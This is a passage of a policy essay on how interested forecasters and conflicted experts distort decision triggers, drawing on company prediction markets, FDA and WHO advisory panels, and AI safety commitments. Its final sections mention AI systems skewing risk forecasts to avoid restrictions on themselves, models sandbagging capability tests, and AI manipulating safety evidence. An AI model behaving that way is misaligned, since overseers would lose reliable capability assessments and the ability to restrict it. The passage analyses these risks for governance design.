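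The bias shrank from one year to the next, but it grew over the life of a typical market. It was close to zero in the first few trades and about 16 cents between the 101st and the 200th. Only popular markets attracted that many trades, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a board can't assume that the closing price, which a trigger would probably use, is the least biased. A large number of traders also doesn't guarantee many independent opinions. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found that Google employees who sat within a few feet of one another tended to trade alike.

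Ford's staff bet on whether focus groups would like possible new features. On average they paid about 11 cents too much, but it is unclear from Ford's data whether they were optimistic or just preferred buying to selling. The errors were worst for features with lukewarm support, which traders priced near 50 cents and focus groups almost always rejected. A trigger set at 50% would have approved some of these. Ford announced in 2011 that it had dropped a bicycle carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner because of the trading. Using the prices to reject features was safer than using them to approve features, since traders seldom undervalued an unpopular feature.

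### Pessimism that lowers a target

Some employees prefer a low forecast. In a chapter on foul play in Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* (2006), Hanson gives the example of a salesman who wants people to expect poor sales so that his results look good by comparison. The available data give this prediction little support.

Hewlett-Packard is a good place to look for such distortion, because the company used its official sales forecasts to set quotas and pay. Chen and Plott ran 12 markets there between 1996 and 1999, all but one of them on sales, and described them in *Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (2002). Between 7 and 26 people took part in each, mostly from marketing and finance, and they traded for a week at lunchtime and in the evening. Hewlett-Packard provided the money, so nobody could lose their own. The organisers added about five people from the company's research laboratories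 who knew little about sales, to give the others someone to trade with.

The markets beat the official forecasts in six of eight cases, but the improvement was small. Three of the six wins were nearly ties, and the markets' average error was about 20%, compared with 22% for the official forecasts. The markets were better at showing whether the official forecasts were too high or too low. In all eight cases, actual sales fell on the side of the official forecast that traders had considered more likely.

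Four of the official forecasts were too low by 9% to 32%, as one would expect if sales staff were protecting their quotas, but two were too high, by 13% and 60%. The market's forecasts missed in the same direction in all six cases, usually by a similar amount, so if anyone was holding the official forecasts down, the market did little to correct it. Google's demand markets and Ford's sales markets showed no sign of deliberate pessimism either.

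None of these markets set a target directly. Chen and Plott mention anecdotal evidence that Hewlett-Packard more than once used the market in preparing an official forecast, which would have given a trader with a quota some reason to bid low. That reason would be much stronger if a company announced that next year's quotas would equal the market price, but nobody has tested this.

### Silence for fear of reprisal

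An employee with bad news may say nothing because a manager might punish her for it. Hanson raises the possibility that a project leader with an optimistic forecast might punish team members who bet against it. Nobody has measured how often fear of punishment keeps employees from trading, and it would be hard to detect because trades that were never made leave no record.

An anecdote from Google suggests that employees will sometimes bet against a company goal. For six quarters, Google had failed to hire a senior executive for an important new project, and employees had bet heavily that it would keep failing. At a company-wide meeting, another executive joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Google then changed its plans and made the hire that quarter. The market prices seem to have prompted the change, and employees could evidently bet against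 the goal without getting into trouble. But Google was unusually open with its staff, and the goal didn't belong to the traders' immediate managers.

Hanson's remedy is anonymous trading. It works only if many employees routinely trade anonymously, since otherwise anonymity looks suspicious, and only if the leader is unwilling to punish the whole team. At Hewlett-Packard, traders could see one another's identification numbers but not their names. But most of them worked for the same organisation, and Chen and Plott expected them to talk to one another.

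Anonymity also hides traders' interests, which others need to know to discount biased trades. A company could reduce this conflict by having an outside operator keep the names and publish only the share of trading that came from the project's own staff. Hewlett-Packard's market already ran on a server at the California Institute of Technology.

### Hanson's other safeguards

Hanson argues that a company should compare a market with the committees, experts and surveys it would otherwise use, because people can lie to those too. An adviser who secretly holds a bet is less trustworthy, so Hanson suggests letting advisers prove what bets they hold, or asking them to trade on their information instead of giving advice. Employees might also withhold information from colleagues to profit from it. A company could prevent this by letting the team trade on its shared information before individual members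 do.

To deter sabotage, he proposes limiting how much an employee can bet against a project. Suppose an employee will gain at least $200 in professional reputation if a project finishes on time, and the company thinks a gain of $100 is enough to stop her from delaying it. The company can then let her pay $50 for a contract that returns $100 if the project is late. She ends up with at least $150 if the project is on time and $50 if it is late, so she is still at least $100 better off if it is on time.

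This limit does not stop her from manipulating a trigger in the project's favour. To save a project she expects to be late, she would bet on success, and Hanson's rule does not limit such bets because they give her more reason to finish on time. If the company used the logarithmic market maker, as Ford and Firm X did, and set b at $100, she could raise the price from 45% to the board's 50% threshold by buying about 20 contracts for less than $10. A company that wants to prevent this has to limit bets in both directions, or rely on colleagues to sell when they think the price is too high.

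Restricting who may trade is Hanson's most general safeguard, and he calls it crude. It can keep out people with a known stake, but every exclusion removes someone who might have corrected the price. If only a dozen people know about a project, excluding its team may leave no informed traders.

### Managers who close the market

A manager who dislikes a market's price may be able to shut the market down instead of manipulating it. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted a market after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle that they aren't free to name. The evidence is anecdotal, and nobody knows how many other managers left a market open after an unfavorable forecast.

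These managers may have had respectable motives. They may already have known about the problem and worried about the effect on morale. If a market reveals that an important project is failing, the company may also have to tell its shareholders or restrict employees' trading in its shares. But an early forecast also makes it harder for managers to blame failure on bad luck. Hanson notes that some managers rely on their staff's overconfidence about deadlines to get more work out of them, and such managers would not welcome an accurate forecast.

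A board that wanted to use a trigger would therefore have to take control of the market away from the people whose projects the market covered. The board should also rely cautiously on the published record, which comes from companies that let their markets run and agreed to share the data. Google never opened markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as revenue from advertising auctions.

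### Why so many company markets ended

A study of prediction markets at Google, Ford and Firm X appeared in 2015, presented as evidence that such markets "work well". Information Transfer Economics (2015) reports Hanson's reply that this depended on what one meant by working, because the companies had discontinued their markets. Inaccuracy doesn't seem to have been the main reason.

*Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* (Hanson, 2007) distinguishes "morale markets", where employees bet on whatever they find interesting, from markets on questions that managers need answered. Morale markets are easy to start, but senior managers pay little attention to them. A third of Google's markets were for fun. The more serious markets often had too few traders or weak rewards, and some were only slightly more accurate than existing forecasts. Others were accurate but upset people by spreading information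 that managers had kept to themselves. Hanson found that front-line staff and top executives liked the idea more than middle managers did, whose influence depends partly on knowing things that others don't.

Insider-trading law discourages companies from asking the most valuable questions. If all employees can bet on a possible merger, they may all learn enough to become insiders, and the law restricts insiders' trading in the company's shares. Hanson would let well-informed people trade shares if they announced each trade in advance, perhaps by an hour, but that would require changing the rules.

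According to Astral Codex Ten, Google's first prediction market wound down after its founders left and nobody knew what to do with it. *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (Schwartz 2024) dates its end to 2011 and adds that gambling law had blocked a public version. Employees started a second market, Gleangen, in 2020. It produced plenty of forecasts, but its organisers struggled to turn them into decisions. A trigger that committed managers in advance to act on a forecast would solve that problem, but it would also give employees a much stronger reason to distort the price.

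Since 2025, employees have had growing opportunities to bet on their companies in outside markets. The employment law firm Littler lists public bets on when a chief executive will resign, when an app will launch and which flavour a tobacco company will introduce. Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* reported in March 2026 that few of the more than 100 firms it contacted had explicit rules about such bets. Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies* reported that GoDaddy and US Bancorp were among a few large companies to disclose bans on insider trading in prediction markets that year.

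Those bans exclude the people most likely to know the outcome, as well as those most able to change it. Public markets also weaken Hanson's safeguards, because an employer can't easily see or limit what its staff hold on an outside exchange. An engineer who had reached her limit in the company's own market could still use another name to bet on a late launch in a public one, and then delay the app.

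## Do conflicts of interest change what expert panels decide?

A company can bar a project's own staff from trading and still get forecasts from everyone else. A regulator judging a new heart drug has fewer people to choose from, because many of the doctors who understand such drugs have worked for the companies that make them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts, called advisory committees, to vote on whether it should approve particular drugs. Each member has one vote, so the result is much like a simple average of opinions with a threshold of one half. Nobody scores the votes for accuracy, and if a drug were rejected, there would be little evidence to score them against, as with a cancelled project.

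An advisory committee's vote comes close to triggering the FDA's decision, but the FDA can overrule it. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, finds that the FDA followed its advisers in most cases. When they disagreed, the FDA was more likely than its advisers to favour approval, and it usually didn't consult them again before approving a drug they had voted against. It also asked committees for votes less often over that period. A researcher interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025) said the FDA had cancelled nearly all committee meetings under the Trump administration.

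### Ties to a drug's maker and ties to its rivals

In a 2006 study, Peter Lurie and colleagues examined the agendas and transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings held between 2001 and 2004 (summarised in Managed Healthcare Executive, 2006). About 28% of members and voting consultants disclosed a conflict of interest, usually a consulting arrangement, a research contract or grant, or an investment. Nearly a quarter of the contracts and grants were worth more than $100,000. At least one person disclosed a conflict in 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of committee members recused themselves.

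Panel members with any conflict of interest were about 10% more likely to vote for the drug under review. Lurie and colleagues commented that "Such a level of bias would never be tolerated in a jury." The most consistent link, however, was among members with ties to a competitor. They also tended to vote for the drug, although its approval would presumably hurt the company that paid them. That doesn't fit simple self-interest. Perhaps people who work with drug companies think better of new drugs.

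The researchers then recounted the votes without the conflicted members. In most meetings, the result became less favourable to the drug, but the recount never reversed the majority.

A vote in February 2005, just after their sample ended, turned out differently. An FDA advisory committee voted on whether the painkiller Bextra should stay on the market and whether another, Vioxx, should return, after evidence that such drugs could cause heart attacks. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the ten advisers with company ties voted 9 to 1 in favour of each drug. The others voted 12 to 8 against Bextra and 14 to 8 against Vioxx. The full committee backed Bextra by 17 to 13 and Vioxx by 17 to 15. The FDA nevertheless asked Bextra's maker to withdraw it two months later, and Vioxx never returned. If the committee's vote had automatically triggered the decision, both drugs could have been sold.

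In a larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) separated kinds of tie more carefully, using 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. The results are odds ratios, which compare a member's odds of voting for the sponsor (the company seeking approval) with those of a member without ties. The last column shows what each ratio would mean if a member without ties had a 60% chance of voting for the sponsor.

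| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (not significant) | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Sits on advisory boards for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 88% |

Advising one company is associated with a much larger difference than advising several. A specialist who advises several may depend less on any one of them, or her loyalties to them may offset each other.

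These differences seldom decide a vote, because they matter only when the result is already close. If three members of a committee of 13 have ties only to the sponsor, and each one's chance of voting in its favor rises from 60% to 69%, the sponsor gains about a quarter of a vote on average. If the three also sat on the sponsor's advisory boards, it would gain nearly a whole vote.

Most of this research examines the members' own finances. Committees also include a patient representative and a consumer representative, who may belong to groups that drug companies fund. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) note in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has paid less attention to such indirect ties.

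### Do companies change opinions or choose people who already agree?

As with securities analysts, a tie to a company may result from a favourable opinion rather than cause it. A better test would compare the same person's votes before and after a company hired them. Assigning ties at random would also be a better test, but no regulator would do it.

*Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees* finds little significant evidence that FDA advisers vote in their financial interests. Their expertise and links to advocacy groups better predicted whether they leaned towards or against approval. It also finds that committee members' average expertise dropped sharply after an act of Congress effectively excluded people with financial conflicts.

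Whether that is a good trade depends on how biased the excluded experts are and who replaces them. Suppose that half of all drugs deserve approval and that an expert with no ties votes correctly on 80% of both good and bad drugs. If a tie only to the sponsor really multiplies the odds of a favourable vote by 1.49, an expert with such a tie will vote for 86% of the good drugs and 27% of the bad ones. She will be right about 79% of the time, so replacing her helps only if the new expert is right more often. An expert on the sponsor's advisory board would vote for 95% of the good drugs and 55% of the bad ones. She would be right only 70% of the time, so a moderately well-informed replacement would do better.

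This calculation treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. A regulator that worries more about approving a dangerous drug should be more willing to exclude panel members, especially if several have ties to the same company and so make the same mistakes. But the figures suggest focusing on close, exclusive relationships rather than treating all research grants alike.

### Payments that arrive after the vote

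Committee members declare their interests before a meeting, so their declarations don't cover payments that companies make afterward. Charles Piller investigated such payments for Science (2018), using federal records from 2013 to 2016. He searched for payments to 107 doctors who had voted on 28 drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2014. Forty of the doctors received more than $10,000 in income or research support from the makers of drugs they had reviewed or from competing firms. Twenty-six of those 40 received more than $100,000, and seven received more than $1 million.

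The prospect of later work can affect a panel member's vote even if no company has promised her anything. If she has seen earlier advisers go on to well-paid consulting work, she can guess that voting against a company might lose her the same opportunity. The FDA told *Science* that members must disclose any prospective employer but not payments they merely expect. Boutilier's scheme of deducting a forecaster's stake from her pay would fail here too, because nobody, including the member, knows the size of the stake when she votes.

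However, the investigation doesn't show that expected payments changed any votes. Companies want to hire leading specialists whether or not they have served on a committee, and the totals include money from competitors, who often stood to lose from an approval. A stronger test would compare the later income of members who voted for a drug with that of members who voted against it. That would be difficult for the blood thinner Brilinta, one of Piller's main examples, because the committee supported it by seven votes to one, which leaves only one opponent to compare.

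Piller's evidence about earlier payments is more troubling, because it shows that the existing rules rely largely on trust even for payments already made. He checked the conflict-of-interest statements in journal articles by the 17 doctors who later received the most money. Eleven had acknowledged support from a competitor around the time they served, and five of those had also acknowledged support from the maker of a drug they reviewed. The FDA had not disclosed any of these ties or issued waivers for them. Some doctors said they had disclosed everything to the FDA, but the agency could not find the forms for two of them.

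Several medical organisations now ask people who write clinical guidelines to avoid financial relationships with affected companies for some time afterwards. A regulator could impose the same condition on its advisers. David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, thought the idea worth discussing but warned that the agency might lose some experts as a result.

### A pandemic declaration that set off contracts

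In 2009 an official judgment directly triggered purchases, whereas drug committees only advise. Several European governments had signed advance contracts with vaccine makers that would take effect when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared phase 6, the top level of its pandemic scale. Britain had such contracts with GlaxoSmithKline and Baxter. On 11 June 2009, after consulting an emergency committee of outside experts, the WHO's director-general declared phase 6 for H1N1 influenza (swine flu).

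The 2009 swine flu pandemic was milder than planners had feared, and governments were left with millions of unneeded vaccine doses. In June 2010, Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the *BMJ* that experts who helped write the WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic drugs and vaccines had done paid work for companies that sold them. The WHO had not published those interests. It was also keeping the names of its emergency committee's members secret, which it said protected them from outside pressure.

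The WHO's official review, led by Harvey Fineberg, reported in 2011 that it found no evidence of wrongdoing and no sign that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions. But it criticised the secrecy about the committee, the weak procedures for handling conflicts of interest, and the lack of a clear measure of the pandemic's severity.

The finding about the declaration is plausible, because phase 6 depended on how widely the virus was spreading between people in different regions of the world, and other scientists could check that. Experts with conflicts of interest therefore had little opportunity to slant their judgment in June 2009. They had more influence earlier, when the WHO was writing guidance on what governments should buy, and excluding them from the emergency committee would have been too late to correct that guidance.

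The contracts also had the wrong trigger. A government needs vaccine for a severe pandemic, but phase 6 measured only how far the virus had spread, so even an honest declaration could lead to an unnecessary order. A second condition on severity would have helped, although early estimates of severity are uncertain and waiting for better ones would delay the vaccine. A right to cancel is simpler, and Britain's contract with Baxter included one. Its contract with GlaxoSmithKline did not, so the government had to negotiate to reduce that order.

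### What disclosure, waivers and recusal can do

Disclosing conflicts of interest is the cheapest safeguard and doesn't exclude anyone. It helps traders who can bet against a biased colleague, but it may not help someone who has to rely on advice and can't tell how much to discount it.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar closely suggested a figure. Advisers paid for the accuracy of the guess suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more if the guess was high suggested about $20 when the guesser didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 when the guesser did. Guessers who knew discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they earned less than guessers who didn't know.

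The advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the guessers to discount what they said, as theories of cheap talk would predict. Or they may have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. Disclosure worked better in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), in which Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers decide whether to accept the conflict. Advisers who would have to disclose it tended to turn it down.

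The FDA's scientists are much better informed than students guessing about coins. They see the same trial data as their advisers and can judge the arguments themselves. But a vote count, like a plain average, doesn't adjust for disclosed financial ties. Disclosure can therefore help only if the FDA considers the discussion as well as the vote, or if the prospect of disclosure leads experts to refuse the money.

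*Recusal* means that a member with a conflict takes no part in the discussion or the vote. A *waiver* lets the member take part anyway. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* reports that in 2006 the FDA granted waivers when a financial interest was too small to be likely to affect the member's integrity and the need for the member outweighed the conflict. The second test is reasonable for a rare disease that only a few people understand, but it lets the most conflicted experts take part when nobody else on the committee can contradict them. The FDA could avoid this by inviting such experts to present evidence and answer questions without voting.

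A panel loses little through recusal when few of its members have conflicts. On the committee that advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines, an average of 6.2% of voting members reported a conflict at each meeting between 2016 and 2024. With 13 or 14 voting members present, that is an average of less than one person per meeting.

### Replacing a whole committee

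The CDC's Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends who should receive which vaccines. Its recommendations shape the CDC's immunisation schedules, which help determine what insurers and government health programmes cover. In June 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members. He cited "persistent conflicts of interest" and called the committee "little more than a rubber stamp for any vaccine", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Conflicts of interest at CDC's ACIP were at 'historic low'*. The former members replied that their committee had been among the most stringent and transparent in the federal government.

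Kennedy told the Senate that 97% of the committee's members had conflicts. Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, trace that figure to a congressional report from 2000 about a single vaccine. They examined 99 of the committee's voting meetings and 86 held by the FDA's vaccine committee, which advises on approval.

| Average share of members reporting a conflict | CDC committee | FDA committee |
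|---|---:|---:|
| 2000–2007 | 27.8% | 9.1% |
| 2008–2015 | 13.1% | 0.0% |
| 2016–2024 | 6.2% | 1.9% |

Most of the conflicts were research support. Since 2016, fewer than 1% of members on either committee had reported consulting fees, shares or royalties. The CDC's figures may be too high, because its records include some past relationships that did not count as conflicts, or too low, because they depend on what members reported. Piller, for example, found ties among drug advisers that the FDA had never made public. But unreported ties seem unlikely to account for the size of the fall in the CDC's reported rate, from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024.

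In September 2025, Kennedy's new committee voted to stop recommending routine COVID-19 vaccination and leave the choice to patients and their doctors. In December, it voted 8 to 3 to make hepatitis B vaccination an individual decision for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus. In January 2026, the CDC cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11 without consulting the committee.

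Medical organisations sued. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the federal judge, Murphy (2026), found that the January changes and the remaking of the committee were probably unlawful. US law requires advisory committees to be balanced, and Murphy wrote that Kennedy had abandoned the rigorous screening his predecessors used to choose members. According to History of Vaccines, the judge found that only about six of the 15 new members had meaningful experience with vaccines. He suspended 13 of the appointments, the January changes and three of the committee's 2025 votes while the case continued.

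The government appealed only against the suspension of the appointments. It said in its *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) that it had argued for suspending only as many appointments as necessary to correct any imbalance. Some of the appeal judges also had doubts about the order at a hearing on 6 October 2026. Raymond (2026) reported in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that the chief judge said the order did not explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified. The committee had not met since Murphy's ruling in March because it no longer had enough members.

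Krishna and Morgan's result on advisers with opposed biases suggests that balancing a panel's views is a good remedy in theory, but someone has to decide which views need representing and who is qualified to represent them. The health secretary appoints the committee and oversees the agency that acts on its advice, so he can change the advice by changing the members. Rules on financial conflicts don't prevent this, because a member can hold a firm view about vaccines without owning shares in a vaccine maker. Fixed terms and an independent body to choose members would make it harder, and the few members with money at stake could still be recused.

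## How can AI governance commitments triggered by forecasts resist interested forecasters?

An AI company that promises to restrain itself usually also decides when the promise applies. Its executives know more about its models than anyone else, but they have a lot to lose from a delay. Tying the promise to a forecast pooled from outsiders could take part of that decision away from them and give the company time to prepare safeguards before it needs them. It would also give staff, investors, rivals and campaigners a reason to distort the forecast.

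### What AI companies have promised

In 2024, Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described what he called *if-then commitments*. Under these commitments, if an AI model gains a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, the company must have certain safeguards in place and will delay the model if they aren't ready. Companies had already begun to make such promises. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later found conditions for halting development in eight companies' policies.

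Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, justifies this on the grounds that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic now publishes safety recommendations for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

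Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has, or is about to have, a model that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that case, it will match their precautions and delay if necessary. Both promises depend on Anthropic's own forecast of its rivals' progress. An executive who wanted to avoid a delay would only have to be unsure whether a rival was close.

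OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) rely more on what models can already do. In May, OpenAI (2026) described its framework as still the foundation of its approach.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments based on present capability | Safeguards for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons | Safeguards before release at a "High" rating; a halt to development at "Critical" until the company has specified safeguards | Safeguards and internal approval before releasing a model at a "critical capability level" |
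| Judgments about the future | Whether AI progress will double in speed; whether rivals will soon have similar models | A superhuman AI researcher counts as a "leading indicator" of self-improvement | "Alert thresholds" warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a separate trust | Company leaders, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |

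No AI company or government is known to have made a binding commitment that depends on a pooled forecast. Google's alert thresholds are the closest equivalent, since they are forward-looking and may use expert assessments. But Google decides how to combine the evidence, and it may respond to an alert by changing the threshold if it judges that the danger is still distant.

Even triggers based on present capability now involve a lot of judgment. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests it had specified in advance, because they might miss new dangers or be stricter than necessary. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* combines test results with "holistic judgment", and OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because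 it could not rule out that the model had done so.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It had tested the model for a few days and consulted experts. "Cannot rule out" is in effect a probability threshold, but outsiders can't tell whether it means 1% or 20%. A commitment based on a pooled forecast would have to state the probability.

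### An outside review and its limits

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, provides the nearest thing to an independent check on these judgments. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks from its models every three to six months, and METR (2026) judged in May that an earlier report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of catastrophe from its models pursuing goals the company didn't intend. Their best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld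 from the public also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

For that review, METR's researchers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it did neither. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that, that same month, Anthropic gave METR researchers much greater access to its systems.

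METR published two further documents in November, based on extensive private data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from helping other developers.

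Forecasters who see only public evidence of a company's progress may all be wrong in the same direction. Those who see confidential evidence depend on the company for access, and outsiders can't check their reasoning.

METR's doubts also have no automatic effect, because under Anthropic's policy the threshold for automated research counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is. The policy makes a full outside review mandatory only if the company has concluded that a model crosses that threshold and its public report leaves out important information. Anthropic's separate Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times.

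### Who would want to move the forecast?

Forecasts about AI already come from expert surveys, forecasting sites such as Metaculus, and markets such as Manifold and Polymarket. A company can show confidential evidence to a panel of experts, but it may also choose the experts. Forecasting sites can score many people, few of whom have inside knowledge. Markets let insiders profit from what they know, but some insiders could delay a model to win a bet.

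Most of these people could have reasons to push a forecast in either direction if it triggered safeguards at one company:

| Forecaster | Reasons to report too low | Reasons to report too high |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff and shareholders | Avoid costs and delayed releases | Impress investors; win a larger budget for safety work |
| Rivals | Avoid a precedent that regulators might apply to them | Slow a competitor down |
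| Safety advocates | Avoid false alarms that discredit later warnings | Bring in safeguards sooner |
| Governments | Keep a national champion ahead | Justify regulation or spending |
| AI systems | Avoid restrictions on themselves or their successors, if they have such goals | Make the outcome easier to predict, if safeguards would do so |

A rule that excluded only the company's shareholders would therefore leave many interested forecasters in the pool. Anthropic's policy sets a higher standard for its outside reviewers. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with anyone there, and they should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income and reputation. But the ban on financial interests covers only Anthropic, so it doesn't exclude someone with shares in a rival.

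AI systems are already helping to assess the risks they pose. In the August report that METR reviewed, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's model Claude reviews Anthropic's assessment of the danger from misaligned models. Such a model may have no preference about the answer, but Anthropic makes the assessment partly in case the model does. Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI can automate research, much of the evidence about AI safety may be suspect, because AI systems could have manipulated it.

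An AI forecaster might also steer decisions even if no one designed it to. Hudson suggests this could happen if a model learned to choose predictions by their expected scores, or if competition favoured the models that scored best. Asking ten copies of the same model would provide little protection, because they would probably make the same mistakes.

### A 30% trigger: writing the question

Suppose an AI company promises extra safeguards if a pooled forecast puts the chance that one of its models will be able to automate most AI research within 12 months above 30%. The safeguards are better protection against theft of the model, closer monitoring of its use inside the company, and limits on who can use it. They cost $60 million and take six months to put in place. If the capability arrives first, the company will have to stop work while it catches up, at a cost of $200 million, so it should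 start early if the chance is greater than 60/200, or 30%. These hypothetical figures include only the company's own losses, so any danger to the public would justify a lower threshold.

The company first has to define the capability, and Anthropic's policy shows how hard that is. One of its tests for automated research is whether the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, with automation as a plausible major cause. If progress normally multiplied a model's effective scale by nine in a year, doubling the rate would multiply it by 81. Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it in July. It decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing it down, leaving overall progress steady. The definition behind a 12-month forecast made in February would therefore have changed by July.

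Our hypothetical company asks a narrower question. Will an outside testing body find, within 12 months, that one of the company's models can complete at least eight of ten research projects that would each take a skilled team a month, at no more than five times the human cost? The testers keep the projects secret and can use the company's strongest unreleased model. Forecasters answer a new version every month, so they are always looking 12 months ahead. The company can't change a question's wording once it is open.

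This stops the company from avoiding the trigger by changing the definition or choosing an easy test. But ten research projects may not capture the ability that matters. A model might also do badly on purpose, which OpenAI calls "sandbagging", so the testers need enough time and freedom to find out what it can really do.

### Choosing and paying the forecasters

The company appoints a panel of eleven forecasters. None may work for an AI developer, own shares in one or its main suppliers, or hold bets on AI progress. They must publish their other relevant interests and agree not to take money from AI companies for two years after they leave the panel. These rules reduce the financial motives for lying, but they exclude many of the people who know most. Strong opinions about AI are harder to exclude, so the panel should include both people who expect rapid progress and people who doubt it.

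The company's own researchers can brief the panel and answer questions, but they don't make forecasts. Even if all eleven panel members are honest, the company can still mislead them by controlling the evidence they see. The panel should be able to ask for specific data and publish a list of the requests that the company refuses. Employees should also be able to contact the panel in confidence. Anthropic already promises to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees and lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously. Wider access makes leaks more likely, and a company may reasonably refuse to share some of its secrets.

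The panel members submit their forecasts privately and at the same time, so nobody can wait to see what it would take to cross the threshold. The company then uses the median, the middle forecast, instead of the average. Suppose the honest forecasts are 22%, 25%, 27%, 29%, 31%, 33%, 35%, 36%, 38%, 41% and 45%. The average and the median are both about 33%. If the forecaster who believes 45% reports zero, the average falls to 29% and the safeguards don't apply, but the median falls only to 31%. The median would fall to 29% if a second forecaster, the one who believes 41%, also reported zero. But using the median also discards strong evidence that only one person has. If the highest forecaster found evidence that raised her estimate from 45% to 95%, the median would still be 33%.

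The company pays each forecaster by the quadratic score on a $20,000 scale. If every monthly forecast counts, the panel costs about $2 million a year. That is enough to reward careful work, but a ten-point lie costs a forecaster only $200 on average. Even a pension could give her a larger stake. If she has $300,000 in a fund with a tenth of its money in AI companies, and stricter safeguards would lower the value of those shares by 1%, she would lose $300. Excluding everyone with a pension would be impractical, so the company has to rely mostly on its choice of forecasters. It should also pay the money into an independent fund in advance and appoint the panel for fixed terms, so that it can't punish unwelcome forecasts. Fixed terms would, however, make it harder to replace forecasters who do the job badly.

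AI systems could make forecasts too, but the company should publish them separately and leave them out of the median. Panel members could still use the AI systems' arguments. Excluding the AI forecasts from the median protects the trigger from a shared error or hidden goal, but it also gives less weight to what may soon be the most accurate forecasts available. Market prices could inform the panel in the same way, but if the price itself were the trigger, anyone with enough money could try to move it.

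### From the forecast to the safeguards

With a single threshold at 30%, a small change in the median can determine whether the company spends $60 million. The company can reduce the reward for lying by splitting the safeguards into three stages that cost $20 million each. It buys equipment and trains staff at 20%, turns on the new security and monitoring at 30%, and restricts access to the model at 40%. A lie that moves the median across 30% then changes spending by $20 million instead of $60 million. But the company starts spending earlier than its own cost estimate justifies, the last protections may arrive late, and interested forecasters have three thresholds to target.

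It also averages the last three monthly medians. If the median has been 20% and manipulation raises it to 45% for one month, the average rises only to 28%, so the 30% stage doesn't begin. But averaging also delays the response when genuine bad news raises the median to 45%. If the median is still 45% a month later, the average reaches 37% and the stage begins. A month's delay matters when the safeguards take six months to put in place, and a longer window would mean a longer delay.

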